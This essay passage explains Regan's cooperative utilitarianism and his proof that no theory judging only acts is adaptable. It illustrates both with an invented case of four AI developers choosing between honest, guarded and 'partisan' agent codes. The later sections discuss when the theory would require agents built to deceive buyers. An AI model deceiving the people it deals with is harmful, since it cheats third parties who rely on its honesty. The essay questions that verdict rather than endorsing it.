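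An adaptable theory must have PropCOP, because every agent might satisfy it. It must also have PropAU, because the agents who satisfy it do their best as a group, and when a group does its best, so does each member. But a theory could have both properties without being adaptable. It might guarantee 20 when all four developers satisfied it, and guarantee that each made a best reply, but still allow A, B and C to settle at 8 when D refused. This last case matters most to developers who expect some of their rivals not to cooperate.

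### Why conditional rules fail

The conditional rule considered earlier for A and B was an attempt to achieve all of this with a code. The table compares that rule with act consequentialism and an unconditional rule. The first column shows the group, and developers outside it install the partisan code whatever happens. The last three columns give the totals the group can produce when all its members satisfy each theory or rule.

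| Developers free to choose | Best total they can produce | Act consequentialism | Always install the moderate code | Moderate code if at least two others install it, otherwise partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 20 | 20 or 8 | 20 | 20 or 8 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 14 or 8 | 14 | 14 or 8 |
| A and B | 8 | 8 or 6 | 6 | 8 |
| A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The conditional rule gives A and B the right answer when C and D refuse. But all four developers can satisfy it either by all being moderate, which is worth 20, or by all being partisan, which is worth 8. The rule only specifies how each developer should respond to the others, and when the other three are partisan, it requires the fourth to be partisan too.

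The rule also lacks PropAU. Suppose B has already installed the moderate code and will keep it, while C and D are partisan. A has only one moderate partner, so the rule requires A to install the partisan code, which gives a total of 4 when the moderate code would have given 6. Lowering the threshold from two partners to one would correct this, but the rule would then require exactly what act consequentialism requires, and would let A and B settle at 6 as well as at 8.

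Regan examines whether a more elaborate rule consequentialism could do better. He imagines a code as a list that gives each agent an instruction, which may depend on what the others do. One such code tells Whiff and Poof each to copy the other. Like Smith's river code, it has no definite value, because both can follow it by pushing or by not pushing. So suppose only codes with a single possible result are eligible. At least three of them then tie for first place:

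- Whiff and Poof both push, whatever the other does.
- Whiff copies Poof, and Poof pushes whatever Whiff does.
- Poof copies Whiff, and Whiff pushes whatever Poof does.

If everyone follows any one of these codes, both agents push and the total is 10. Barnes proposed that an act is right if it conforms to some ideal code, meaning any code that ties for best when everyone follows it. But if neither agent pushes, Whiff is following the second code on the list and Poof is following the third, so both conform to an ideal code and the total is 6. Choosing one of the three codes for everybody would prevent this, but under any of them at least one agent would push even if the other refused to.

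According to Regan, the trouble is that rule consequentialists add conditions to their rules to deal with people who don't comply, but then choose among the rules by asking what would happen if everyone complied. Several codes can be equally good by that standard and still disagree completely about what to do when somebody refuses.

### The proof

Regan proves that no theory that judges only acts can avoid failures like these. He calls such a theory "exclusively act-oriented". For each agent in each situation, it sorts the available acts, such as pushing a button or installing a code, into permitted and forbidden ones. At least one act is always permitted, and which acts are permitted may depend on what other people do. An agent satisfies the theory if and only if it does a permitted act, regardless of how it reached its decision, what it believed or what it was trying to do.

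The proof assumes that some theory of this kind, T, is adaptable, and derives a contradiction from the case of Whiff and Poof.

1. Since T is adaptable, it has both PropAU and PropCOP.
2. Suppose Poof does not push. T must permit Whiff to do at least one of two things, push or not push.
3. T cannot permit Whiff to push. If it did, Whiff could satisfy T while producing 0 when he could have produced 6, and T would lack PropAU. So T permits him not to push, and permits nothing else.
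4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, T permits Poof not to push, and permits nothing else.
5. Now suppose that neither pushes. By steps 3 and 4, each is doing a permitted act. Since T judges only acts, satisfying it takes nothing more, so both agents satisfy T.
6. The total is 6, although the two could have produced 10. Everyone has satisfied T without producing the best possible consequences, so T lacks PropCOP. This contradicts step 1.

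Therefore, no theory that judges only acts is adaptable. The proof uses only PropAU and PropCOP, so it establishes the stronger result that no such theory can have both properties. The four developers could replace Whiff and Poof in the proof. When the other three are partisan, any theory with PropAU must permit a developer only the partisan code, because the moderate code would reduce the total from 8 to 4. If all four are partisan, they all satisfy the theory, yet they miss a total of 20.

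The fifth step depends on T's judging only acts, and Regan shows why with a deliberately silly theory. Under this theory, each agent must push if the other pushes. If the other doesn't push, the agent must also refrain and move his finger farther from his button than the other agent does. Whiff and Poof can't both satisfy the theory by refraining, since they can't each move a finger farther than the other. They can both satisfy it only if both push. The theory is adaptable in this case because it requires something beyond the choice between pushing and not pushing, even though the extra requirement is pointless.

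Giving agents a better way to calculate does not solve the problem. Suppose each developer had an infallible procedure for identifying the act that act consequentialism requires, the procedure took no time or effort, and the theory required developers to use it. If four partisan developers all used it, each would correctly find that the partisan code was its best reply, so they would remain at 8.

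### How far the proof reaches

The proof requires a case in which everyone can be stuck in a bad pattern and any agent who left it while the others stayed would make things worse. Regan thinks that many of the cases utilitarians have long argued about are like this, including voting, paying taxes and conserving scarce resources. But not every bad pattern qualifies. Suppose Whiff and Poof produce 10 if both push and 6 otherwise. If neither pushes, both satisfy act consequentialism, because neither could change the result by pushing alone. But with these numbers, anyone who satisfies a theory that requires both to push, whatever the other does, produces the best result they can.

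Regan's proof matters to the developers only if a few moderate codes among partisan ones lower the total. That happens when trusting agents lose more to partisan ones than everybody gains from the trusting agents' honesty. If the total stayed at 8 with one or two moderate developers, instead of falling to 4 and 6, "always install the moderate code" would be the best policy for any group, whoever refused to join. A developer that believes restraint does no harm even when few others practise it can therefore adopt this simple rule and ignore the proof.

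Hooker's theory judges acts by whether the best code forbids them, so the proof applies to it and it cannot be adaptable. It fails when A alone has a moderate code and the total is 4. This may not count against Hooker, since he judges codes by the results of accepting them and never claimed that people who satisfied the best code would produce the best results open to them.

Regan gives two reasons for concentrating on satisfaction. The first is that one can prove things about what follows when people do what a theory requires, but it is very hard to say anything general about what follows when they merely accept it. He also thinks that difficulties in applying a theory should be handled with rules of thumb, and that redesigning the theory around those difficulties loses sight of the behaviour it is supposed to require. He admits that a full defence would have to settle whether people discover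 morality or invent it. Someone who thinks of a moral code as something to be taught has little reason to accept his standard. The running example makes his standard look more natural than it may be in practice, because it assumes that each developer gets exactly the code it intends.

R. M. Hare's two-level theory raises a different doubt. Hare held that people should normally follow firm, fairly simple principles, and should use utilitarian calculation only to choose those principles and to handle unusual cases. In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a critical notice of Regan's book, Sobel (1985) reports that another reviewer, Raymond Frey, had asked whether such a theory is exclusively act-oriented. Sobel thinks that some rivals to Regan's theory probably are not, in which case the general proof doesn't apply to them. They might still fail, but showing this would require examining each one.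 Sobel observes that Hare's theory has neither PropAU nor PropCOP, and is not meant to have them.

Sobel also finds an ambiguity in "everyone satisfies the theory." It could mean that everyone satisfies the theory together, which is almost certainly what Regan means, or that everyone does what would satisfy it as things now stand. Suppose both people are pushing in the case worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Any theory with PropAU must tell each of them to stop, but if both did, they would produce 0. Sobel argues that if PropCOP is read in the second way, no theory of any sort can have both it and PropAU.

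Another way around the proof is to judge groups as well as individuals. According to Sobel, Earl Conee described a theory that places act-utilitarian obligations on every group of agents, organised or not. Toby Ord made a similar proposal in a comment on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*. When neither Whiff nor Poof is going to push, Ord would say that the pair ought to push, although it is false that Whiff alone ought to. On this view, if D refuses, A, B and C as a group ought to install the moderate code, even though each of them individually ought to keep the partisan one.

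This identifies what has gone wrong at 8, which act consequentialism cannot do. But the blog's author objected that only individuals make decisions, so it is unclear what force an obligation on a set of individuals could have. A would receive both verdicts and still have to decide which code to install. Regan keeps all the obligations on individuals but drops the assumption that a theory should judge only their acts. His theory also requires each agent to have certain attitudes and beliefs about the others.

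## Cooperative utilitarianism: joining whoever else is cooperating

Cooperative utilitarianism tells each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. An agent satisfies it by reasoning in a certain way and then acting on the result. Someone who does the right act for selfish reasons hasn't satisfied it, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to the theory. But Regan still has to show that the requirement makes sense, because whether Whiff is cooperating seems to depend on whether Poof is, and vice versa.

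### Harrod's second refinement

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested the basic idea in 1936. He was thinking of practices such as keeping promises, which would do a lot of good if people generally followed them, but can do harm in a particular case. His first refinement of utilitarianism was, roughly, to consider what would happen if everyone in similar circumstances acted alike. For practices that people do not generally follow, he added a "second refining process", in which a person asks whether the practice does enough good to outweigh the loss when only conscientious people follow it. Harrod expected the objection that nobody is perfectly moral, and answered that one need only count those "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case".

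Harrod admitted that deciding who is sufficiently moral would be complicated, but thought a rough answer would do. He believed that moral people already make such calculations implicitly in everyday life. Jonathan Harrison, one of the few philosophers to notice the proposal, dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan thinks Harrison was mistaken but agrees that the proposal raises serious difficulties, which he addresses in the most technical part of his book.

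### What counts as cooperating

In the original case of Whiff and Poof, total utility is 10 if both push their buttons, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. To analyse cooperation, Regan adds the assumption that not pushing is in each agent's own best interest, whatever the other does.

If Poof is selfish and doesn't push, Whiff cannot cooperate with him. The best Whiff can do is not push either. Suppose instead that Poof is just as selfish but pushes because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. Whiff, who is unselfish and knows what Poof will do, pushes too, and the total is 10. Regan denies that they have cooperated, because Poof was not trying to achieve anything together with Whiff. Whiff's attitude and conduct are faultless, but he can't cooperate with someone who isn't cooperating with him. If both agents were selfish and both made Poof's mistake, they would again produce 10,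 but at most they would have cooperated in spite of themselves. Similarly, a developer might install a moderate code only because it wrongly expected higher profits. Its agents would behave well, but the developer would not be a cooperator.

Good intentions are not enough either. Poof might want the best joint result but wrongly believe that it requires him to push and Whiff not to. Or he might understand the situation but falsely believe both that Whiff is selfish and that Whiff thinks pushing is in his own interest. In both cases Poof pushes, and Whiff can predict this and push too, for a total of 10, but Poof does not see Whiff as a partner in what they are doing.

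One could continue this list indefinitely. Poof might know that Whiff is well-meaning but think him misinformed, or might think that Whiff thinks Poof is selfish, and so on. Since nobody could hold correct beliefs at every level, Regan asks for less. The members of a group are cooperating if they meet four conditions:

- Each is trying to achieve an aim they share by coordinating with the others.
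- Each understands the situation and knows that the others understand it and share the aim.
- Nobody has a false belief about what the others believe, though people may have no beliefs at all at the higher levels.
- Each does the act that the best joint pattern requires. A willing and well-informed Poof might still fail to push because his finger slipped.

People can cooperate without an agreed plan. Whiff and Poof could do so without ever having spoken, if each was confident of the other's goodwill and understanding. Agreements themselves depend on something like cooperation, since people often keep an agreement only because they expect others to keep it.

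Regan concedes that his definition may be narrower than ordinary usage, because it requires a shared aim. Many people would say that two prisoners who both resisted the temptation to betray each other had cooperated, even if each cared only about his own sentence. If two companies wanted to protect their own profits and so refrained from deceiving each other's customers, they would also be cooperating in this ordinary sense, but under Regan's definition they would not be cooperating in producing the best consequences.

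His account resembles the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions, and both draw on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. But Lewis and Schelling mostly discuss cases in which everyone involved wants to coordinate and understands the problem. A moral agent can't assume that, and has to find out who else is cooperating.

### The five steps

Cooperation is something a group does, so an individual might seem unable to obey an instruction to cooperate when nobody else is willing. The words "with whoever else is cooperating" are meant to solve this problem. Regan breaks the instruction down into five steps:

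1. Be ready to do your part in the best joint pattern for the cooperators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Identify the other cooperators. These are the agents who are also willing, who understand the situation, and who have correctly identified the cooperators themselves.
3. Ascertain how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond to whatever the cooperators might do.
4. Work out the best joint pattern for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
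5. Do your part in it.

"Identify" and "ascertain" mean only forming a correct belief. Whiff may know Poof well, watch him, or guess right, and he may form the belief before Poof acts. The theory is therefore objective, like act consequentialism, so a careful but mistaken agent does not satisfy it.

The case of the selfish Poof shows how the steps work. At the second step, Whiff finds that Poof is not a cooperator. At the third, he finds out what Poof will do. Whiff should push if Poof will push by mistake, and refrain if Poof will refrain. In each case Whiff is the only cooperator, and the best joint pattern for a group of one is the best act available to its member. A lone cooperator therefore does what act consequentialism requires. Regan calls this "co-operating with the empty class". He compares it with a remark by Colin Strang about a lifeboat that needs a crew of two. A lone volunteer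 can only stand and wait, and nobody expects him to attempt the impossible.

The first step of cooperative utilitarianism requires an agent to be ready to cooperate, even if no one else is. If two agents both refrain from cooperating out of selfishness, each satisfies act consequentialism but fails this first step.

### A first argument that the theory is adaptable

The five steps suggest a short argument that cooperative utilitarianism is adaptable, meaning that the agents who satisfy it always do the best they can as a group. These agents are all ready to do their parts, identify one another as the cooperators, and are right about how everyone else behaves. They therefore all arrive at the same best pattern for the group, and each does his part in it.

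Regan points out that the argument depends on the second step. If Whiff mistakes a non-cooperator for a cooperator, he may do his part in a pattern that the other person abandons. And if Whiff and Poof could both satisfy the theory while each regarded the other as a non-cooperator, both might refrain, each making the best of what the other did, for a total of 6. The theory would then have the same defect as act consequentialism.

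A proposal by the economist John Harsanyi runs into this problem. Harsanyi distinguished "rigid" agents, whose behaviour can be predicted with reasonable certainty, from "flexible" ones, and suggested that flexible agents do whatever is best for all of them together. If neither Whiff nor Poof is going to push and each knows this about the other, each will classify the other as rigid, conclude that he is the only flexible agent, and refrain. Both have followed Harsanyi's advice, yet the total is 6, because behaviour alone does not distinguish cooperators from non-cooperators.

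Cooperators also have to keep cooperating with each other after somebody refuses. Regan describes a weaker theory that requires agents to follow cooperative utilitarianism only until they correctly exclude someone from the group. After that, each agent need only satisfy act consequentialism. This theory has both PropAU and PropCOP but is not adaptable. Under it, if D refused the moderate code, A, B and C could settle at 8 rather than 14.

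The short argument succeeds only if the agents who satisfy the theory can identify one another, and it is not obvious that they can. Whiff has to decide whether Poof has correctly identified the cooperators. That depends on whether Whiff is a cooperator himself, which depends on whether he has judged Poof correctly. Whiff may also seem to need to know whether Poof will push. But if he knew that, he could already apply act consequentialism, and the new theory might seem to add nothing.

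### Why extra checks only move the mistake

Regan writes out a series of procedures and finds where each one fails. The first is close to the five steps, except that Whiff counts every agent who is willing and is attempting the procedure as a cooperator. He does not check whether they carry it out correctly.

Suppose both agents are willing to cooperate and each knows it. Whiff works out that the best pattern is for both to push, and he pushes. Poof makes a mistake at the fourth step, concludes that the best pattern is for Whiff to push alone, and refrains. The total is 0. Whiff has followed the procedure perfectly, but given what Poof did, he could have produced 6 by refraining. The procedure is not adaptable, because it doesn't require Whiff to notice Poof's mistake.

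In the second procedure, Whiff also checks Poof's earlier steps for mistakes before acting. If he finds one, he removes Poof from the group of cooperators and works out the best pattern again. This would deal with the mistake just described, but Poof can now make a mistake in his own check of Whiff. Suppose Poof has done everything correctly so far but wrongly concludes that Whiff has made a mistake. He removes Whiff from his group, decides that Whiff won't push, and refrains. Whiff has correctly found no mistakes in Poof's earlier steps and has already pushed, so the total is 0 again.

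A third procedure adds a check on the first check. Poof can then make his mistake in the second check, while Whiff correctly concludes that all is well. However many checks there are, Poof can go wrong at the last one, and nobody can carry out an infinite number.

Regan rejects a single check that covers everything, including itself, because it is circular. At this step, Whiff would look for any mistake Poof had made earlier or was making at the same step. But whether Poof is making a mistake there depends on whether he is judging Whiff correctly, which depends on whether Whiff is making a mistake there. Whiff would already have to know what the step requires of him in order to find out what it requires.

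### Procedure P

The procedure that works, which Regan calls P, starts with everybody in the group and gradually removes those who turn out not to belong. In simplified form, it requires an agent to do the following:

1. Count everyone else as a possible cooperator.
2. Remove anyone who will not carry the procedure through in the proper form. This includes anyone who will fail to take the next step that their own conclusions call for, or who will finally act against the plan they have arrived at.
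3. Ascertain how everyone outside the group behaves.
4. Work out the best joint pattern for the remaining group, including yourself.
5. Check whether any remaining member has skipped an earlier step or made a mistake at one. If so, remove all who have, and return to step 3.
6. If there are no mistakes, find out whether any remaining member is going back to step 3 for another round. If so, remove those who are not, and go back yourself.
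7. If nobody is going back, do your part in the pattern.

The sixth step is the important addition. Suppose Poof makes the mistake that defeated the second procedure, wrongly deciding at step 5 that Whiff has made a mistake. Poof removes him and goes back. Whiff has found no mistake so far, but at step 6 he sees that Poof is starting another round, so he starts one too. When Whiff reaches step 5 again, Poof's mistake is at an earlier step, so Whiff can detect it. He removes Poof, finds out that Poof will not push, and does not push either. The total is 6, which is the most Whiff can produce given what Poof does.

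P avoids the circle because no step requires an agent to judge whether others are making a mistake at that same step. At step 5, the agent considers only mistakes at earlier steps. At step 2, the agent looks ahead, but only to whether people will act consistently with their own beliefs, true or false. At step 6, the agent considers whether others actually go back, regardless of whether they should.

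Whiff can't check whether Poof judged him correctly at step 2 without knowing how he himself will finish the procedure. Regan solves this problem by having Whiff assume that anyone who removed him at that step was wrong. This assumption is true if Whiff goes on to follow P correctly.

The rounds also end. Each return from step 5 removes at least one person, and the number of people is finite. An agent returns from step 6 only if somebody else is also going back, and nobody can keep going back forever.

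With P, Regan can prove what the short argument only assumed. The agents who satisfy P make no mistakes, so they never remove one another. They all remove the same other people at the same points, so they always arrive at the same best pattern.

They also stop together. When they reach step 6, there are three possibilities:

- Two or more members of the group are going back. Every agent who satisfies P then sees at least one other person going back, and goes back too.
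- Exactly one member is going back. This cannot happen. If that member satisfied P, he would see nobody else going back and would have stopped. If he did not satisfy P, those who did would have seen him and gone back as well.
- Nobody is going back. Everyone in the group then acts on the same pattern.

The whole group therefore does the best it can, given how everyone outside it behaves. When a group does its best, so does every smaller group within it, including the group of agents who satisfy P. Regan also proves that by this stage the group contains only agents who satisfy P, so they have identified one another exactly.

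If Whiff and Poof reach step 6 without making a mistake, P doesn't settle whether they stop or go through the steps again. Either is correct as long as they both do the same. Act consequentialism similarly allows both agents to push or both to refrain, but here the choice doesn't affect the outcome, because they end up pushing either way. The proof also assumes that there is always a single best pattern. If several are equally good, the agents need a further step at which they all settle on the same one.

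P is only one model of cooperative utilitarianism. Regan could have used procedures that differed in detail, but all of them would start by treating everyone as a possible cooperator and then exclude those who are unwilling, misinformed or mistaken about who else is cooperating. P also answers the worry about information. Whiff has to know that his fellow cooperator, Poof, has reasoned correctly and will act on his own conclusion, but he never has to find out directly whether Poof will push. Act consequentialism requires different information, though what P requires may be no easier to obtain.

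### Partners and circumstances

Regan thinks his theory is attractive even apart from the proof. Act consequentialists, he writes, regard other people's behaviour as "on a par with the winds and the tides". They may try to influence it, but they still treat it as part of the circumstances in which they act. People following an unconditional rule, by contrast, can ignore what others are doing.

Conditional rules are meant to combine the two approaches, but they don't distinguish people who can be relied on to cooperate from those who can't. Under cooperative utilitarianism, the reliable people act together in response to what the others do.

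Regan, who was a singer, compares morality to singing in a chorus. If the singers all know their parts and stick to them without listening to one another, the result may be fairly decent, but to sing really well they have to listen and tune to one another and breathe together. The comparison makes the theory's appeal easy to see, but singers in a chorus can hear one another. People who must act without knowing much about the others are more like singers in separate rooms, and a written part may be their best guide.

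### Is the theory too complicated to use?

Nobody could go through P before every moral decision, and Regan does not expect anyone to. He thinks people should use a simplified procedure in which they are ready to do their part, try to identify others who are willing, form a view about how the rest will behave, work out the best pattern as well as they can, and act on it. Act utilitarians use rules of thumb in much the same way.

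In simple cases, the short version may be enough to satisfy the full theory. Suppose Whiff and Poof each think the other is willing to cooperate, perhaps from experience or from a general trust in people. Each sees that pushing together is best, assumes that the other sees it too and will deliberate no further, and pushes. If they are right, they have done everything the theory requires with reasoning no more complicated than common sense.

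When thousands of people are involved, nobody could investigate each of them. Regan proposes sorting people into types by similar situation, then estimating how many of each type are willing to cooperate and how many of the others will do each available act. He says one could revise the full theory in the same way without losing adaptability, but he omits the proof.

Regan's practical procedure is simpler but loses the guarantee. It is close to the first of his trial procedures, in which a single mistake by Poof leaves Whiff pushing alone for a total of 0. Regan accepts that people who use it will usually fail to satisfy cooperative utilitarianism in complicated cases, and that they are more likely to fail than people using a good act-utilitarian rule of thumb are to violate act utilitarianism. But not every failure does harm. If Whiff mistakes a selfish person for a cooperator, and that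 person happens to act as a cooperator would have, the result is just as good. And someone who learns that another would-be cooperator has misunderstood the situation should use that knowledge, even though the simplified procedure doesn't call for it.

### Following the theory and conforming to it

Regan shows that cooperative utilitarianism fails if it drops its burdensome reasoning and requires only the act to which that reasoning would lead. The revised theory would tell each agent to do whatever cooperative utilitarianism would direct him to do if he applied it. Suppose Whiff and Poof both selfishly refrain from pushing. If Whiff had applied cooperative utilitarianism, he would have found that Poof was unwilling to cooperate and was not going to push, so he would have refrained. The same is true of Poof. Both therefore conform to the revised theory, yet the total is 6.

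The theory can't leave out how agents reason, because what Whiff ought to do depends on how Poof decides as well as on what Poof does. Whiff has a partner if Poof follows the theory, but not if Poof merely does the same act as someone who followed it.

For the same reason, act consequentialists cannot get the theory's benefits by adding "follow cooperative utilitarianism" to the list of available acts. When Poof selfishly refrains from pushing, Whiff produces 6 either by following the theory or by simply not pushing. Act consequentialism permits either choice, so both agents may still refrain from pushing without following the theory.

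A person choosing a theory to live by might object to Regan's method of judging theories by people who merely happen to do what they require. It would seem more useful to judge a theory by people who regularly work out what it requires and then do it. Others may come to expect this of such people and behave differently as a result, and Regan's test leaves those effects out.

The reply is that Regan is asking a different question, which is what theory best expresses the aim of doing as much good as possible. If some people satisfy a consequentialist theory even once, by accident, one would expect them to have done as well as they could on that occasion, but act consequentialism can't guarantee that they have. Besides, Regan's own theory does require people to follow it, though not habitually, since Whiff and Poof could each know that the other was following it just this once.

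The objection still matters for a company choosing a long-term policy, because the company also needs to know what happens when people try to follow the theory and fail.

### Beliefs that make themselves false

Cooperative utilitarianism requires correct beliefs that people often lack the evidence to form, but Regan does not think this makes the theory impossible to satisfy. Act consequentialism also requires acts that people may be unable to identify, and critics do not usually say that it therefore demands the impossible. An agent could hold the required beliefs if he knew which ones they were. He does not need to be able to believe things at will, because the theory could require him only to formulate the right propositions and act on them.

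One kind of case is more difficult for Regan's theory. Suppose Whiff decides first, and his beliefs somehow affect Poof's willingness to cooperate. Poof becomes unwilling if Whiff believes he is willing, and willing if Whiff believes he is unwilling. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness will be false, so Whiff cannot satisfy the theory.

Regan considers two remedies. The first is to exclude anyone disposed to react in this way from the group of cooperators. The theory would remain adaptable, but this seems hard on a Poof who turns out to be perfectly cooperative. The second is to require people to satisfy the theory only if they can. The theory would then no longer be strictly adaptable, but it would differ from the original only in these abnormal cases.

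He does not choose between the remedies. He expects such cases to be rare, and thinks any plausible adaptable theory would face the same problem, since it would also have to require beliefs about other people. He calls the difficulty troublesome but not devastating. In a note, he says cases where one agent's decision affects whether another cooperates are probably the most important unfinished work on the theory.

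### The cost of deciding

The definition of adaptability counts the consequences of the acts that people choose, but not the other consequences of how they choose them. This makes no difference to act consequentialism, which does not require any particular way of deciding. Cooperative utilitarianism does require one, and Regan admits that his theory benefits from the exclusion.

Regan distinguishes two kinds of excluded drawback. Applying the theory takes time and effort, which may be worth more than the difference between the best pattern and the next best. Applying it could also do more serious harm. Regan imagines a mad telepath who monitors Whiff's thoughts and will blow up Macy's, the department store, if he catches Whiff applying the theory. Whiff would then do far more harm by reasoning correctly about the buttons than he could by pressing the wrong one.

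Whiff could first use cooperative utilitarianism to choose a method for deciding about the buttons. He could choose cooperative utilitarianism itself, act consequentialism or a coin toss. If the telepath objects only to his using cooperative utilitarianism on the buttons, Whiff will correctly conclude that he should use another method. But the telepath might also object to his using the theory to choose a method. Whiff could then use the theory to choose a method for choosing a method, and the telepath could object to that too.

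Regan concludes that the defect is incurable, but argues that every theory has some such defect. A theory that judges only acts can't be adaptable. A theory that requires anything else can have terrible results if a telepath objects to that requirement. So no theory can guarantee that the people who satisfy it will produce the best results in every possible case.

He also argues, less conclusively, that his own theory comes closer to that ideal than any theory that judges only acts. Mad telepaths are rare, and the benefits of coordination are usually much larger than the burden of following the simplified procedure. In principle the burden is smaller still, because the theory requires agents only to hold the right beliefs and does not count the work of discovering them. This is less reassuring in practice, because discovering what others intend often takes the most effort, especially among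 competing companies with reasons to hide their intentions.

Act consequentialists have less of an advantage here than they seem to. They can satisfy their theory without any special reasoning, but in practice they too rely on rules of thumb, and a telepath might object to those just as strongly. Regan declines to assume that Whiff would know by common sense when a decision was not worth the trouble or when a telepath made it dangerous, since he refused to let act utilitarians say that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. He claims only that common sense can help his theory as much as it helps any other, and he accepts that no theory can fully settle when people should abandon the methods it requires.

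## What cooperative utilitarianism tells developers to install

Regan wrote about people rather than companies, and nobody appears to have published an application of his theory to AI developers. Applying it to A, B, C and D means using invented totals to reach conclusions he never drew. It also means assuming that each cooperator knows who the others are and what everyone else will do, which competing companies would often find hard to discover.

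### From four cooperators to one

Suppose D will install the partisan code whatever happens, while A, B and C all want the best total and understand the market. Each of the three is ready at the start to install whichever code the group's best pattern requires of it. Each identifies the other two as cooperators, learns that D will install the partisan code, and compares the totals the three can still produce. The highest is 14, which they reach if all three install the moderate code, so each of them does.

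The table applies this reasoning to smaller and larger groups and shows the results beside those of the other two theories. Developers outside the group install the partisan code whatever happens. The column for rule consequentialism assumes that the moderate code is best for everybody, as it was on Hooker's test.

| Cooperators | Code that cooperative utilitarianism requires | Total under cooperative utilitarianism | Total under rule consequentialism | Totals that act consequentialism permits |
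|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Moderate | 20 | 20 | 20 or 8 |
| A, B and C | Moderate | 14 | 14 | 14 or 8 |
| A and B | Partisan | 8 | 6 | 8 or 6 |
| A | Partisan | 8 | 4 | 8 |

When three or four developers cooperate, the group does best with the moderate code, so cooperative utilitarianism and rule consequentialism agree. The two theories disagree when C and D both refuse, because A and B then do best with the partisan code. A lone cooperator does what act consequentialism requires. In the first three rows, act consequentialism also permits a worse total that no developer could improve by changing only its own code.

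The two older theories fail in different cases. Following rule consequentialism loses nothing when three or four developers cooperate, 2 units when two do, and 4 when A is alone. Act consequentialism leads to no loss when A is alone, but it allows a loss of 2 with two cooperators, 6 with three and 12 with four. Act consequentialism would therefore be the greater risk for a developer that expected many others to cooperate, and rule consequentialism for an isolated one.

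In a comment on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a reader suggests checking such answers by looking for "cabal equilibria", patterns that no set of players can improve for themselves by changing their strategies at the same time. When C and D refuse, two moderate codes pass this test if A and B consider changing only one at a time, but fail if A and B consider changing together, because that would raise the total from 6 to 8.

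Philosophers are still trying to remove the gap in act consequentialism by other means. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) proposes a "Multi-Agent Consequentialism". He argues that in a broad class of cases, an improved theory can guarantee that people who all do what is right achieve the best joint results. He also argues that the guarantee fails in another important class, though he doesn't regard this as fatal to consequentialism.

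### Cooperators with partisan codes

Cooperative utilitarianism requires A and B to build agents that deceive third parties whom A and B care about. This may seem perverse, but Regan accepts a similar verdict about a public lawn. People have 1,000 opportunities a year to take a short cut across it, and the best number of crossings is 100. But suppose 500 selfish walkers will cross whatever anyone else does, and 500 crossings do all the damage that walking can do. Cooperative utilitarianism then requires the 500 unselfish walkers to cross as well, because they would lose the short cut by going round and wouldn't save any grass.

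Regan contrasts this with utilitarian generalisation, the view that people should do what would be best if everyone in their position did it. Under that view, the unselfish walkers would go round the lawn to no benefit, because it doesn't take the selfish walkers into account. A more flexible version that let some people cross would still be based on about 100 of all 1,000 walkers crossing, so only about 50 of the unselfish ones would cross.

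The developers' case is harder to accept than the lawn case because the last 500 walkers harm nobody, whereas A's partisan agents would cheat particular buyers. The totals already include those buyers' losses, so a consequentialist who accepts the totals has to say that sparing them would cause larger losses for other people. Anyone who thinks deceiving a buyer is wrong even when it does slightly more good will see the verdict as a reason to reject the theory. Hooker's appeal to considered moral convictions is strongest in this case.

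Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, offers another way to resist the verdict. Many philosophers believe that a good group action can give its members reasons to take part, but only if enough of the others are willing. Woodard rejects this "willingness requirement" and argues that there is sometimes a reason to play one's part unilaterally. If he is right, A may have a reason to install the moderate code just because it would be best if all four developers did so, even though C and D won't. But it would take a further argument to show that this reason outweighs the 2 units lost when A and B are both moderate, or the 4 lost when A is moderate alone.

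### Why cooperators need not share a code

A and B have a less troubling option if they can build a third kind of agent. Under a guarded code, an agent is honest but avoids deals it cannot verify. A guarded buyer's agent would describe its principal's needs truthfully and decline to buy the bicycle if the seller refused to let anyone inspect the latch.

Researchers have begun to study training that could produce part of this behaviour. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines an agent's loyalty as control over information. A loyal agent keeps outsiders from inferring private facts they could exploit, and it bases its decisions on authorised evidence even when a counterparty tries to manipulate it. Relying on authorised evidence is close to the caution of a guarded code. But the definition doesn't ensure honesty, because an agent could meet both requirements and still lie to the other side.

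An agent can also be too cautious, which in a market means giving up good deals along with bad ones. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that speak to other people for a principal, such as a commercial service that negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone. These agents have to protect private information, hold their principal's position under pressure and decline requests that the principal has not authorised. But they must not become so defensive that they refuse the principal's own cooperative requests.

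Suppose that C and D are partisan, that A's customers mostly buy expensive second-hand goods, and that B's mostly buy cheap things. If either A or B is guarded, deception becomes less profitable for C and D, so the other's customers benefit too. A's caution does more good than B's because more money is at stake in each deal. Once A is guarded, making B guarded too would lose B's customers more in refused deals than they would gain from extra protection. The table gives invented totals that fit this description.

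| | B moderate | B guarded | B partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| A guarded | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| A partisan | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The best joint pattern is for A to install the guarded code and B the moderate one, for a total of 11. Cooperative utilitarianism requires this pattern, under which neither developer's agents deceive anyone. The earlier instruction to be partisan therefore depended on the short list of options as well as on the refusal of C and D. Act consequentialism permits the pattern worth 11, but it also permits both developers to stay partisan, for a total of 8, because the total would fall to 7 or 4 if only one of them switched.

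If A and B had to share a code, they could produce at most 10. A rule consequentialist could reply that one code might assign different conduct to different companies, for example by requiring caution from any developer whose customers mostly buy expensive second-hand goods. Regan similarly concedes that, in the lawn case, a utilitarian generaliser could treat any difference between walkers as morally relevant if it helped them divide up the crossings. But the rule consequentialist's code would still need a clause for the refusal of C and D, and Hooker is reluctant to add such clauses.

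Different roles create a practical difficulty when it doesn't matter who takes which. Suppose a moderate A and a guarded B would also produce 11. There would then be two best patterns, and A and B would have to settle on the same one. Regan, drawing on Thomas Schelling, recommends looking for cues. If two people can win a prize by separately writing the same word, "heads" or "tails", most will write "heads". People who know baseball will pick Sandy Koufax if asked to agree on one of Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Koufax, because he is the only pitcher. Precedent can also be a cue, including when people need to act differently. Once A and B had taken different roles by luck, they could keep them.

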